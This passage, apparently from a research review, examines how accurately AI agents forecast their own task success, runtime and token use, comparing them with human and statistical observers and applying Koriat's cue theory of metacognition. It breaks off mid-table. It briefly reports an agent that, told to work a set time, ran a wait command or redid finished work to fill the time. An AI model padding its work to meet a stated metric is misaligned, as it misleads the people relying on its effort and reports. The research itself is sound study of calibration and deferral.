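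*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) compared people with GPT-4o using identical evidence. People were better at predicting whether, when and by what approach 100 AI-related advances would happen. But GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and neither the people nor the model were forecasting their own work.

### A test on long tasks

No study yet seems to compare how accurately people and AI agents forecast the agents' success on long tasks. Barkan and colleagues noted in 2025 that comparisons of human and model forecasts had covered only single-step questions, and their own experiment on longer tasks had no human forecasters. Surveys of delegation don't collect forecasts. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), for example, measures how much people trust an agent, a human worker or a mixed team with an activity, which can't be scored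 against an outcome.

A direct test could use several hundred software tasks with hidden checks, drawn from code that neither the agents nor the engineers had seen. Before the work starts, the agent, a fresh instance of its model and a group of engineers would read the issue, look through the code without running anything, and estimate the agent's chance of success. The agent and the fresh instance would forecast again at the halfway point and once the patch is finished. Different engineers would also forecast at each of these points, using the log at halfway and both the log and the patch at the end. Each agent would attempt every task several times, so that the researchers could tell whether a forecaster recognizes a bad run or only a hard task.

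Half of the forecasters of each kind should see the agent's results on earlier tasks. This would show whether engineers who don't see these results are as optimistic as the traders on Manifold, and whether an agent uses the results as well as engineers do. Most of the engineers should not see the agent's forecast. The students' observers saw the students' forecasts, and the two sets of forecasts correlated at 0.57 to 0.65, so the observers were not independent judges. A separate group of engineers could see the agent's forecast, as they would at work, to test whether it improves their own.

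The test would need many tasks. In *rTaste*, which had 415 experiments, the difference in Brier score between agents and fresh instances had an uncertainty of about ±0.015. Similar forecasts on the 100 tasks that Kaddour and colleagues used would have an uncertainty of about ±0.03. With engineers it would probably be larger, because they would disagree with an agent more than its own copy does. If five engineers each spent 20 minutes on each of 400 tasks, the forecasts made before the work would take about 670 hours in total. Having them forecast only the 100 tasks would take about 170 hours, but the test would detect only a large difference.

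## Which cues make self-forecasts go wrong

The agent and the engineer both have to infer the chance that the login repair will succeed, because neither can observe it. They infer it from cues, such as the wording of the bug report or a test that passes on the first try. Research on memory provides a theory of how people make such inferences. In *Monitoring One's Own Knowledge During Study*, Koriat (1997) investigated what students rely on when they predict whether they will remember what they have just studied.

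The students saw pairs of Hebrew words for a few seconds each. After each pair, they stated the chance that they would later recall the second word when shown the first. One view is that people sense how strong a memory is and report it. Koriat argued that they infer its strength from three kinds of cue:

- Intrinsic cues are features of the item. "Cow" and "milk" look easy to remember together, and "citizen" and "fox" look hard.
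- Extrinsic cues are the conditions of study, such as how often the student has seen the pair.
- Mnemonic cues are inner signals that arise during the work, such as how easily the second word comes to mind.

Students' forecasts of their own recall fully reflected the difficulty of the word pairs but underestimated the benefit of repeated study. In the first experiment, 16 students studied the same 50 pairs twice. Their recall rose by 30 percentage points, but their forecasts rose by only 16. Another 16 students studied two different lists. Across both groups, recall was 29 points higher for easy pairs than for hard ones, and forecasts were 35 points higher. In a second experiment, with four rounds of study, forecasts still rose less than recall, even for students who heard a tone after each wrong answer. If students could sense the strength of a memory, repetition should have raised their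 forecasts as much as their recall.

On this theory, a forecast's accuracy depends on how closely cue utilization (how strongly a cue moves the forecast) matches cue validity (how strongly the cue is associated with the outcome). Forecasts go wrong when utilization exceeds validity or, as with repetition, falls short of it.

### A weak cue that moves the forecast too far

Suppose an agent receives 100 bug reports, and half of them name a file that the reporter blames. Reporters often guess wrong, so the agent completes 26 of the 50 repairs where the report names a file and 24 of the other 50. The cue's validity is 4 percentage points (52% against 48%). But the agent forecasts 85% when the report names a file and 45% when it doesn't, so the cue's utilization is 40 points.

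| Forecast, file named | Forecast, no file named | Overconfidence | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.305 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.282 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 0.52 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.250 |

The second row subtracts the agent's overconfidence from each forecast. The score is still worse than in the third row, where the agent ignores the cue and always states the base rate. When half of the tasks carry the cue, the loss has two separate parts:

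Brier score = best score possible with this cue + overconfidence² + (utilization − validity)² / 4

For the agent's original forecasts, this is 0.2496 + 0.0225 + 0.0324. Without overconfidence, using the cue beats ignoring it only if its utilization is less than twice its validity. A correction learned from past outcomes could move the forecasts to 0.52 and 0.48, but the AUROC would stay at 0.52 because the cue barely predicts which repairs will succeed. An engineer who trusts the named file as much as the agent does will make the same mistake, so their agreement is not evidence that the forecast is right.

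### When an observer should do as well

Koriat also tested whether the students' cues were private. In the second experiment, he randomly paired each student with another and used the partner's forecasts to predict the student's recall. He measured accuracy with gamma, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. If ties are left out, AUROC equals (1 + gamma) / 2, so a gamma of 0.66 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.83.

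| Gamma with the student's recall | First round | Fourth round |
|---|---|---|
| Student's own forecasts | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| Partner's forecasts | 0.63 | 0.58 |

In the first round, the students relied mainly on how closely the words were related, which anyone can see, so the partner's forecasts worked nearly as well. Language models with similar estimates of difficulty can forecast for one another in much the same way. With practice, the students relied less on relatedness and more on their own experience with each pair, and the partner's forecasts became less accurate relative to theirs.

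Koriat attributes the students' later advantage to privileged access, but the partners had never seen the students' test results, which held most of the useful information. From the second round on, a student's previous test predicted the next one about as well as the student's own forecasts did, with average gammas of 0.91 and 0.92 when Koriat divided the forecasts into high and low. An observer with the earlier results could have nearly matched the students. The same may be true of an agent whose advantage comes from seeing its own tests fail, because an observer can read the log.

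Other cues are harder to share with an observer. *Metacognition and mindreading* (Koriat and Ackerman, 2010) distinguishes forecasts based on a theory from forecasts based on experience. People can apply a theory, such as "related words are easier to remember", equally well to themselves and to others. The effort of memorizing a difficult word pair is an experience, which an observer may not notice or may not know how to interpret.

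To test this, the researchers had 40 students study word pairs at their own pace and also watch a video of another student doing so. The viewers couldn't see the words. The researchers cut the video so that each pair appeared to take either 5 or 10 seconds.

| Average forecast of recall | Short study time | Long study time |
|---|---|---|
| For oneself, as the first task | 75.2% | 53.9% |
| For the other student, as the first task | 58.4% | 53.5% |
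| For the other student, after forecasting for oneself | 69.8% | 52.6% |

Students forecasting their own recall expected to remember fewer of the pairs they had studied for a long time, and they did. Observers made little use of study time until they had forecast their own recall. In a later experiment, students who had studied the pairs without making forecasts didn't use it when forecasting for others either. Forecasting their own recall apparently drew students' attention to the pattern in a way that studying alone did not.

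In another of their experiments, where words were paired at random, students relied on study time more than its validity as a cue justified. Their forecasts for themselves were 9.6 points lower after long study than after short study, but their recall was only 1.3 points lower, a difference that chance could explain. The observers avoided this mistake because they ignored study time.

The same cue can also move forecasts in opposite directions. In *Judgments of Learning Depend on How Learners Interpret Study Effort* (Koriat, Nussinson and Ackerman, 2014), learners gave lower forecasts after longer study when they took the extra time as a sign that the item was difficult, but higher forecasts when they saw it as time they had chosen to spend. Similarly, an agent may take 80 steps because it is stuck or because it is testing thoroughly, and a forecaster can't tell which from the step count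 alone.

### From students to agents

The three kinds of cue have rough counterparts in the login repair:

| Kind of cue | Student learning word pairs | Agent repairing the login service | Can an observer use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | How closely the words are related | Wording of the bug report | Yes |
| Extrinsic | Number of study rounds | Available tools and the limit on steps | Yes, if told |
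| Mnemonic | How easily the second word comes to mind | Fluency of the agent's own trace, such as reaching a fix without backtracking | Partly |

This mapping applies Koriat's theory of human memory to AI agents and is not an established result. Language models may not combine cues the way people do. The mnemonic row is the least certain because a student's sense of ease is private, while most of an agent's trace is text that anyone with the log can read. An observer would miss only the signals that stay in the agent's hidden states or in reasoning that the log omits.

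If the mapping holds, an observer should forecast as accurately as the agent before the work starts, when both know only the task and its conditions. Agents would also adjust their forecasts too little for extra tools or a larger budget, as the students did for repetition. Nobody seems to have tested the second prediction.

Studies of cues in language models vary in the strength of their evidence. Suppose an agent gives low forecasts whenever a bug report mentions a database. The word may be lowering the forecasts, or database faults may be harder for the agent to fix. Comparing different reports can't fully separate these explanations, even with statistical adjustments. A stronger test is to give the agent the same task twice and change only the cue, so that difficulty stays fixed.

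### Surface difficulty in the Delegate Game

In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Christopher Ackerman (2025; not Koriat's co-author Rakefet Ackerman) looked for the cues models use to decide whether they can answer a question. The models first answered 447 difficult science questions and 500 factual ones, in both multiple-choice and short-answer form. They then played the Delegate Game, in which a model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate to maximize the team's score. The prompt listed 50 earlier questions and showed which of them the teammate had answered correctly. Ackerman didn't ask the models for probabilities because a model might give the confidence that usually accompanies such a question in its training data.

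Many models tended to keep the questions they had answered correctly before, even after the analysis adjusted for surface cues such as a question's subject, length and answer type. The relationship was weak, with partial correlations no higher than 0.3 for any of the 17 models on any question set. Surface cues were often at least as closely related to which questions the models kept.

Some models used those cues in the wrong direction. Nearly 30% of the question features that predicted delegation were associated with higher accuracy, so the models were delegating the kinds of question they were better at. For example, several delegated more of the factual questions with numerical answers, although they had done better than average on them. Such a cue is worse than the named file in the bug reports, because a model that followed it would rate its chances lower on questions it was more likely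 to answer correctly.

Ackerman also asked the models directly how confident they were that they would answer each question correctly. In most comparisons, stated confidence followed the surface cues more closely than the game decisions did. It was also less closely related to the uncertainty in the probabilities the model had assigned to the answer options in the first test. A model's choices may therefore depend more on internal information about its answer than its stated forecasts do.

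But models' choices about when to delegate have their own biases. OpenAI's models tended not to delegate, and some models rarely did so even when the teammate had a perfect record. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 delegated well enough for its team to outscore what the stronger player would have achieved alone, by 5.4 points on one question set and 8.6 on another. The prompt never showed Claude Opus 4.1 its score on the 50 earlier questions, but when explaining its decisions, the model put that score at 22% in one reply and 64% in another.

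All the findings about surface cues are correlations. Ackerman didn't rewrite any question to need a number instead of a name, and numerical questions may differ from the others in ways the adjustment missed. The record of what the models knew was also noisy, since their answers in the game differed from their earlier answers nearly 30% of the time.

### Effort as a neglected cue

If people treat effort as a warning sign, a model's rating of its own effort might also help predict failure. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 12 models on 38 tasks, from chess and coding to proverbs and moral judgments. After each answer, the model rated seven things from 1 to 10: effort, understanding, ability, pleasantness, self-esteem, relevance to its goals, and confidence.

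Ratings of effort or ability usually predicted failure better than confidence did. Effort was most useful on tasks that required reasoning, while ability and confidence were most useful on tasks that mainly required recall. On the harder tasks, the best single rating beat confidence by an average of 0.067 AUROC for proprietary models and 0.089 for open ones. A user would gain less than this, because the researchers picked the best rating for each model after seeing the results.

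Combining the ratings helped when a statistical model learned how to weight each one. The best of these methods improved on confidence alone by 0.107 for proprietary models on the hard tasks and by 0.169 for open models. A plain average of all the ratings did about 0.1 worse than confidence alone for both groups. The ratings of pleasantness, self-esteem and goals added little individually.

In Koriat's terms, effort seems to be a valid cue that models use too little when they state their confidence. But the evidence is again correlational, and it mixes different tasks. A model could rate every chess problem as more effortful than every proverb and fail more often at chess. Its effort ratings would then predict failure even if they carried no information about the particular attempt. Effort was also most often the best predictor within subject areas, which weakens this objection, although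 each area still combined several tasks. Bhattacharyya and colleagues didn't ask a second model to rate the effort each task would take, so an observer's rating might predict failure just as well.

### Wording in the model's own reasoning

*Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing fluency as a cue. Seven models reasoned in writing about 21,500 multiple-choice questions. The researchers measured confidence as the probability a model gave to its chosen option, not as a stated forecast, and used regression to find words and short phrases in the reasoning that were associated with high or low confidence.

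For one DeepSeek model, "really stuck" was associated with low confidence, but "options hmm" and "answer wait let" were associated with high confidence, even though they look like signs of doubt. These phrases are shortened because the analysis dropped common words. Across models, even meaningless repetitions such as "option option" were related to confidence. Many of the phrases most strongly linked to confidence had little relationship with accuracy.

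Ozaki and colleagues tested whether the phrases cause the confidence by telling the models to avoid the five most strongly linked to it. Calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.198 to 0.166 for a Qwen3 model and from 0.415 to 0.334 for Nvidia's Nemotron. They take this as evidence of a causal effect, but accuracy also rose, from 75.9% to 82.6% for the Qwen3 model and from 27.4% to 50.1% for a Qwen2.5 model, so better answers could explain part of the improvement in calibration.

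A bigger problem for the researchers' interpretation is that calibration error fell for five of the seven models when they were encouraged to use the same phrases. The interpretation predicts that error would rise. Perhaps any instruction about how to reason changes both the answers and the confidence. A cleaner method made the phrases less likely during writing, without any instruction. It reduced calibration error for several models and left accuracy mostly unchanged, which is better evidence that wording itself has some effect.

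### The model's own answer

Chat software labels each passage of a conversation as coming from the user or the model. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) used these labels to change a single cue, the apparent source of an answer. They asked six open-weight models (4 to 70 billion parameters) questions from a broad multiple-choice exam. Each of the four options appeared once as the model's own answer and once as the user's, and the model rated how likely that answer was to be correct.

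| How the model expressed confidence | Average increase for its "own" answer | Range across the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the word "true" | 15.8 points | 7.0 to 31.2 |
| Percentage | 18.1 points | 1.5 to 35.4 |
| Words from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 points | 2.5 to 46.1 |

The question and answer were identical in both versions, so neither difficulty nor correctness can explain the increase. The label also gave no evidence of correctness in this experiment, because the researchers attached it to every option, right or wrong. In normal use it might give some, since a model presumably chooses the right option more often than chance.

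Presenting the answer as the user's also improved calibration, and it requires no retraining. It reduced the average ECE by between 0.098 and 0.261, depending on how the model expressed its confidence. The benefit may not be as large for agents, though. Three-quarters of the options in the experiment were wrong, so almost anything that lowered confidence would have improved the scores. The same change could make an agent that completes 80% of its tasks underconfident.

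*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) offers a possible mechanism. It traced stated confidence to a circuit inside the model that responds to the answer the model has committed to, largely regardless of whether that answer is correct.

The own-answer effect could help explain why Claude models' confidence rose during runs in Barkan and colleagues' experiment but fell in Kaddour and colleagues'. The conversation labeled the work as the forecaster's own only in Barkan and colleagues' experiment. Kaddour and colleagues' check for favoritism couldn't detect an effect of this label, because its reviewers were also fresh instances. Fresh instances have other weaknesses, including a tendency to become more confident when a patch looks plausible.

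If the effect extends from exam answers to whole runs, an agent could forecast its success less accurately than a copy of itself reading the same log, because the agent would have a misleading cue despite having at least as much information. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues didn't test agents. A researcher could test this by stopping a run and asking the same model for two forecasts, one with the log labeled as its own work and one with it labeled as another agent's.

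### Recognizing a cue and using it

An agent may also recognize a good cue and still not use it. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) measured the two abilities separately. Their scenarios describe two sources that disagree about a fact, such as an object's location or the time of a future event, and give each source's history of correct and incorrect reports. The model has to identify the source with the better history in one request and choose between the two claims in another.

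The researchers then exchange the sources' histories and leave everything else alone. If source 1 supports claim A and source 2 supports claim B, the influence of the histories is

P(model chooses B | source 2 has the better history) − P(model chooses B | source 1 has the better history)

A model that always follows the better history scores 100 points, and one whose choices don't depend on it scores zero. Six of the 13 models show how little recognition guarantees:

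| Model | Identifies the more reliable source | Change in choices when histories are exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |

The models that made little use of the histories responded to other cues. GPT-5.4's choices changed by 70.2 points depending on whether several reports came from independent observations or from a single one. Qwen3.5-27B's changed by 43.7 points with the order of the information, which has no bearing on who is right. The scenarios have no correct choice until someone verifies the fact, so a small response to the histories isn't necessarily a mistake. But a model that never responds to them fails to use relevant evidence that it can identify almost perfectly.

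When two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models received the evidence as a structured record, adding an explicit principle for weighing it increased the influence of the histories by 39.2 points in one model and 47.2 points in the other. A 9-billion-parameter model showed no comparable change. At least some models' use of a cue therefore depends partly on their instructions.

The experiment concerned conflicting sources, not self-forecasts, but an agent's own record is a similar kind of cue. When Barkan and colleagues offered GPT-4.1 further tasks with its earlier failures still in the conversation, it accepted them about as often as before. An agent may be able to repeat its base rate without using it in its forecasts. A developer could test this by giving the agent the same bug report twice, once with a stated success rate of 35% on similar repairs and once with 70%, and measuring how much the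 forecast changes.

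## Forecasting how long a task will take

Before assigning the login repair, the engineer may want to know whether it will take the agent ten minutes or two hours. An error of ten minutes hardly matters in a three-hour run but is large in a five-minute one, so researchers usually measure errors in duration forecasts as factors. If the agent forecasts 15 minutes for each of two repairs, and one takes 5 minutes and the other 45, both forecasts are off by a factor of three, the first too high and the second too low.

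miss for one run = the larger of forecast / runtime and runtime / forecast

The typical miss is the geometric mean of these factors, which for two runs is the square root of their product. Here it is √(3 × 3) = 3. Bias is the geometric mean of forecast / runtime, so overestimates and underestimates cancel out. Here it is √(3 × 1/3) = 1, meaning no average bias, even though both forecasts were off by a factor of 3.

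Another useful measure is the slope, which shows how closely forecasts follow runtimes:

log(forecast) = constant + slope × log(runtime)

Forecasts rise in proportion to runtimes when the slope is 1 and don't follow runtimes at all when it is 0, as in the example. An agent that always forecasts twice the true runtime has a slope of 1 and a typical miss of 2, and its user can correct the forecasts by halving them.

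### Forecasts and measured runtimes

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, October 2026) asked three agents how many minutes each of 222 tasks would take them. The tasks came from 18 benchmarks and ranged from science questions to training a small language model. The agents then did the tasks in separate sessions with no time limit. In a shared session, an agent that remembered forecasting 15 minutes could make the forecast come true by stopping then.

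| Agent | Median forecast | Median runtime | Forecasts that were too high | Bias | Typical miss | Slope (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 min | 13 min | 63% | 1.3 | 2.6 | 0.89 (0.78–0.99) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 min | 10 min | 66% | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.12 (0.97–1.29) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 min | 6 min | 83% | about 3 | 3.8 | 0.89 (0.78–1.01) |

The agents mostly overestimated their runtimes, whereas people tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take. Sol had the largest typical miss, mainly because it worked faster than the other two but gave similar forecasts. Dividing its forecasts by three would remove most of its overestimation. Fable's forecasts had little bias but were still typically off by a factor of 2.6, so a forecast of 15 minutes could mean a runtime of 6 minutes or 39. Some of this error is unavoidable, because runtimes vary between attempts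 at the same task and each agent did each task only once.

The slopes near 1 show that the forecasts followed runtimes across this wide range of tasks. But an agent could achieve much of that by recognizing that a multiple-choice question takes less time than rebuilding a program, and still be unable to tell which of two login repairs will take longer.

### Why other studies found worse forecasts

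A preliminary study by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko used only ProgramBench tasks, in which an agent gets a working program and its documentation, but not its source code, and has to write a new version from scratch. On average, Claude Opus 4.8 forecast 99 minutes and took 85, and 64% of its forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual runtime. GPT-5.5 forecast 72 minutes on average and took 17.5, and only 1% of its forecasts were that close.

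Opus seems to be a much better forecaster than GPT-5.5, but its slope was only 0.24, compared with 0.19 for GPT-5.5. Both models forecast roughly an hour and a half for most tasks, which happened to be about how long Opus usually took. When Opus finished in under 25 minutes, it had overestimated by about as much as GPT-5.5 did on the same tasks.

The narrower range of tasks probably explains part of the difference from the main study. GPT-5.5's runs all lasted between 5 and 38 minutes, so there was little variation to predict. The models were also older and had to state their forecast in the first line of the session in which they did the work. A follow-up with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol let the agents read the documentation or try out the program before forecasting. This did not consistently reduce their errors, and it led Sol to predict longer times.

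*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, April 2026) tested much shorter tasks, most of which took between 1 and 90 seconds. Its headline result, that models overestimate how long they take by a factor of four to seven, describes the two larger models. Across 68 tasks, the median forecast was 6.1 times the actual duration for GPT-5 and 3.6 times for GPT-4o. Two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, tended to underestimate, and their forecasts had no significant correlation with actual durations. On six longer tasks that required tools, forecasts were off by a factor of five to ten.

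Garikaparthi also asked the models which of two tasks would take them longer. They were nearly always right about randomly chosen pairs, so Garikaparthi then tested them on 26 harder pairs. In 11 of these, the task that sounded harder took less time. In one, a programming exercise rated "hard" took 9.4 seconds and a logic puzzle rated "medium" took 10.1. GPT-5 chose correctly in only 2 of the 11 pairs, which suggests that it was judging duration by apparent difficulty.

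This result is weaker than it looks. A model that guessed at random would do that badly about 3% of the time, but Garikaparthi tested four models, and if all four were guessing, there would be about a 12% chance that at least one did that badly. The other three scored between 45% and 55%. Differences of less than a second also matter little to an engineer planning an afternoon's work. The success on random pairs is more relevant, although those pairs often differed in duration by a factor of two to four.

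### Looking back and keeping to a schedule

An agent should find it easier to say how long a task took than how long it will take. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested this on 23 finished runs per agent. With a tool that reported the elapsed time, the agents' answers were almost exact. With just the ordinary session record, Sol's typical miss was still only 1.07. When the researchers removed timestamps and other clues about time from the record, along with the model's hidden reasoning, Sol's typical miss rose to 5.38, and Astra's and Fable's rose to about 2.6. Short science questions caused most of Sol's and Astra's errors. Without them, the misses were 1.7 for Sol, 1.4 for Astra and 2.0 for Fable.

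The agents therefore seem to work out the time from their logs, which an observer can also read. In an earlier study with 200 runs in each of two harnesses, the number of visible events in the log predicted runtime slightly better than the agent's own estimate afterwards. In Anthropic's Claude Code, the event count had a correlation of 0.91 with runtime, compared with 0.86 for the agents' estimates. In OpenAI's Codex, the correlations were 0.52 and 0.48.

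Keeping to a requested duration is a different skill from forecasting one. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked the agents to work for a set time, Astra finished within 5% of that time in 63% of runs, Sol in 39% and Fable in 4%. Astra's typical miss was 1.18 when following a set duration and 2.9 when forecasting one. An agent following a set duration can keep checking a clock and can fill or cut short the remaining time. The researchers could classify how Astra spent its time in 158 of these runs. In 14, it seemed to finish the task and then ran a command to wait until the time was up. In another 74, it went back over work it had already done.

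Fable was the best of the three at forecasting but the worst at following instructions about time. When the researchers asked the agents to work 16 times as long on the same task, Fable worked only 1.9 times as long, while Astra worked 12.1 times as long. Accurate forecasts therefore don't show that an agent can keep to a deadline, so an engineer who needs one to stop by noon should test that separately.

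### Tokens instead of minutes

Developers usually charge for agents by the token, so several studies have asked agents to forecast tokens instead of minutes, and agents tend to underestimate them. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models look through the code for each of 500 software problems and then estimate how many tokens a repair would use. The correlation between forecast and actual use was at most 0.39, and all eight models underestimated their use, especially of input tokens. A harness sends the model the whole conversation again at every step, so the input grows quickly over a long run.

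Much of an agent's token use is also unpredictable. On average, the most expensive of four runs of the same task cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. Forecasting cost more than twice as much as doing the task for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, but less than 6% as much for GPT-5.2.

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied forecasts made during a task. They recorded complete runs by five models on box-pushing puzzles, web research, software repairs and managing a simulated warehouse. They then replayed each run and asked the same model at every turn how many more tokens it would need to finish. The model gave a range or said the task was impossible. For the warehouse, it forecast money, time and storage space instead of tokens.

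In all 20 combinations of model and environment, the ranges were too low more often than too high. On software repairs, GPT-5.2 Instant's ranges contained the true figure 44% of the time, the best result of the five models, compared with 6.5% for Qwen3-235B's. In runs that eventually failed, the models still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Even so, stopping a run as soon as the model declared it impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used on failed runs, depending on the model, while lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

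Training on past outcomes helped with the puzzles. Before training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's ranges contained the true figure 10.5% of the time. The best trained version reached 47%, and the middle of its range had a median error of 28%. But trained models kept only 17% to 36% of their score when Lin and colleagues tested them on a different kind of task.

It may seem contradictory that agents overestimate minutes and underestimate tokens, but both can be true of the same run:

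runtime ≈ tokens written / tokens written per second + time spent waiting for tools

Suppose an agent expects to write 20,000 tokens at 20 tokens per second, so it forecasts about 17 minutes. It then writes 40,000 tokens at 80 per second and finishes in about 8 minutes, ignoring tool time. It wrote twice as many tokens as it expected but took about half as long. No study seems to have asked agents for both forecasts on the same runs, so this is only a possible explanation. Differences in the tasks and prompts may also contribute.

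### Where the estimates might come from

A model cannot directly measure how fast it is running. For example, Garikaparthi notes that a 200-token program might take 4 seconds on one machine and 20 on another, and the prompt doesn't specify which machine the model is on. A developer can also change a model's speed without changing the model itself.

Models may have better information about length than about speed. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained a simple probe on models' hidden states to estimate how many tokens remained in a response. The probe outperformed statistical baselines, and its estimate rose by more than 70 tokens on average when the model wrote a word such as "Wait" to reconsider. The study covers single responses, and it doesn't show that models can use this information when asked for a forecast.

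A model that cannot gauge its own speed may base its forecasts on the human working times in its training text, which often describes how long people take to fix bugs or write reports. This would explain why the larger models in Garikaparthi's study predicted tens of seconds or minutes for tasks that took a few seconds.

But models do adjust their estimates for who is doing the task. In a preliminary study, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked models the same question about their own time and a skilled professional's. Claude Fable 5's estimates for the professional were about four times as long as those for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. For rebuilding LuaJIT, a fast version of a programming language, Fable forecast 480 minutes for itself and 240,000 for a person. The models forecast no speed advantage for themselves on short tasks and roughly a tenfold advantage on long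 ones. They may be starting from a human time and reducing it too little when the task is short. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko say their experiments can't settle where the estimates come from. Telling an agent its generation speed before it forecasts would be a direct test.

### An observer with a log of past runs

Records of past runs show how long an agent's work has actually taken, which is information the agent lacks. In the ProgramBench study, GPT-5.5's runs lasted between 5 and 38 minutes. An observer who always forecast the average from earlier runs, 17.5 minutes, would never have been off by more than a factor of 3.5. GPT-5.5's own forecasts averaged about four times its actual runtime.

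No study seems to have compared agents' forecasts of their own runtimes with those of an observer who has such a log. In *How Long Will My Language Model Run?*, Molakalapalli, Wei and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison, but asked models how long other AI models would take to train or run on particular hardware. For text generation, Claude Opus 5.5's average error was 4.5 times that of a statistical predictor fitted to 32 measured examples. When Claude saw five measured examples, the difference was no longer clear. The predictor's advantage seems to have come largely from the examples, which an agent could also read. On one set of training jobs, Claude had the lowest percentage error even without examples.

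In the closest test on agents' own work, agents forecast their token use. Bai and colleagues argued that an agent has privileged access to what drives its token use, such as the tools it would call and how much planning it would do. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' forecasts with those of two observers that used past runs. One always gave the median from the same agent's runs on other tasks in the benchmark. The other was a trained predictor that also used the task description and, once the run had started, the run's log. The table gives average errors on SWE-bench Verified in thousands of tokens. Forecasts made before a run were for its total token use, and those made during a run were for the tokens remaining.

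| Agent | Before: agent | Before: past median | Before: trained predictor | During: agent | During: past median | During: trained predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 152 | 179 | 144 | 126 | 130 | 80 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 139 | 171 | 151 | 122 | 133 | 89 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 164 | 193 | 158 | 132 | 151 | 70 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 195 | 232 | 213 | 158 | 177 | 106 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 221 | 284 | 192 | 173 | 198 | 124 |
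| Llama-3.2-3B | 265 | 302 | 272 | 214 | 218 | 152 |

Before the run, all six agents forecast more accurately than the past median, and each beat the trained predictor about half the time. The agents had looked through the code first, while the predictor had only the task description, so the agents could have done this well without private information about themselves. During the run, the trained predictor was far more accurate than every agent. GPT-5.4 and Llama barely beat the past median, even though it was a single fixed number that wasn't adjusted for how much of the run was over.

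The trained predictor's uncertainty ranges were also more accurate. Ouyang and colleagues asked for ranges that should contain the true total 90% of the time. Of the ranges given before the run, 82% of the predictor's and 53% of the agents' contained it. But the researchers had used past outcomes to adjust the predictor's ranges and not the agents', so recalibrating the agents' ranges might close part of this gap.

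The log helps less when the work is unfamiliar. On a type of task missing from its training data, the predictor's error during a run was 1.47 times that of the agent's own forecasts. After training on 20 tasks of the new type, its error fell to 0.85 times the agent's. A few dozen logged repairs might therefore be enough for an engineer to beat the agent's forecasts partway through a run. Some operators already use such logs. *JS²* (2026), a system for scheduling agents' requests, uses past runs and signs such as errors and retries to estimate how many steps a run has left.

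Another outside forecast comes from software experts, who had rated how long a professional would need for each problem that Bai and colleagues used. These ratings had a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.32 with the tokens agents used. If both followed bell-shaped distributions, that would equal an ordinary correlation of about 0.48, higher than the 0.39 that the best agent achieved for its own use. The comparison is loose because averaging token use over several models and runs makes it easier to predict.

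Ofengenden and Andriushchenko have released their runs, so researchers could use them to make the missing comparison between agents' and an outside observer's forecasts in minutes. For each task, the observer would forecast the same agent's median runtime on the other tasks from that benchmark. If the typical error were below 2.6, the observer would beat all three agents without reading the task.

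## Should self-forecasts decide when an agent defers or escalates?

An agent that forecasts its own success can use the forecast to decide whether to go on alone or escalate, which means handing the task to a person or a stronger system. The right choice depends on the chance of success and on the stakes. Suppose a successful login repair brings a gain of *B*, a failed one causes a loss of *L*, and escalating costs *E*, mostly in the engineer's time. If the chance of success is *p*, acting is worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average and escalating is worth −*E*. The agent should therefore act only if

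*p* > (*L* − *E*) / (*B* + *L*)

With *B* and *L* both at 1 and *E* at 0.1, the threshold is 0.45. An agent that forecasts a 73% chance of success will act. If its true success rate is 35%, as it was for GPT-5.2-Codex's finished patches, acting loses an average of 0.30 per repair, compared with 0.10 for escalating.

The costs can matter as much as the forecast. If the engineer is asleep and a delay until morning raises *E* to 0.6, the threshold falls to 0.2, and the same agent is right to act. The formula also assumes that an escalated task brings no gain. If whoever takes over succeeds with probability *q*, the threshold becomes

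*q* − *E* / (*B* + *L*)

If *E* is 0.1 and a colleague completes 90% of such repairs, the threshold rises to 0.85. The examples below use the simpler formula unless they include *q*.

### What a corrected forecast is worth

Suppose the agent would succeed at 35 of 100 repairs, and its forecasts only weakly separate successes from failures. The 50 repairs with higher forecasts include 21 successes, and the 50 with lower forecasts include 14. That gives an AUROC of 0.58, the same as for GPT-5.2-Codex's patches. A perfect correction would change the forecasts to 0.42 for the higher group and 0.28 for the lower group. Both are below the 0.45 threshold, so the agent would escalate every repair.

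| Forecasts | Repairs attempted | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected, all above 0.45 | 100 | −30 |
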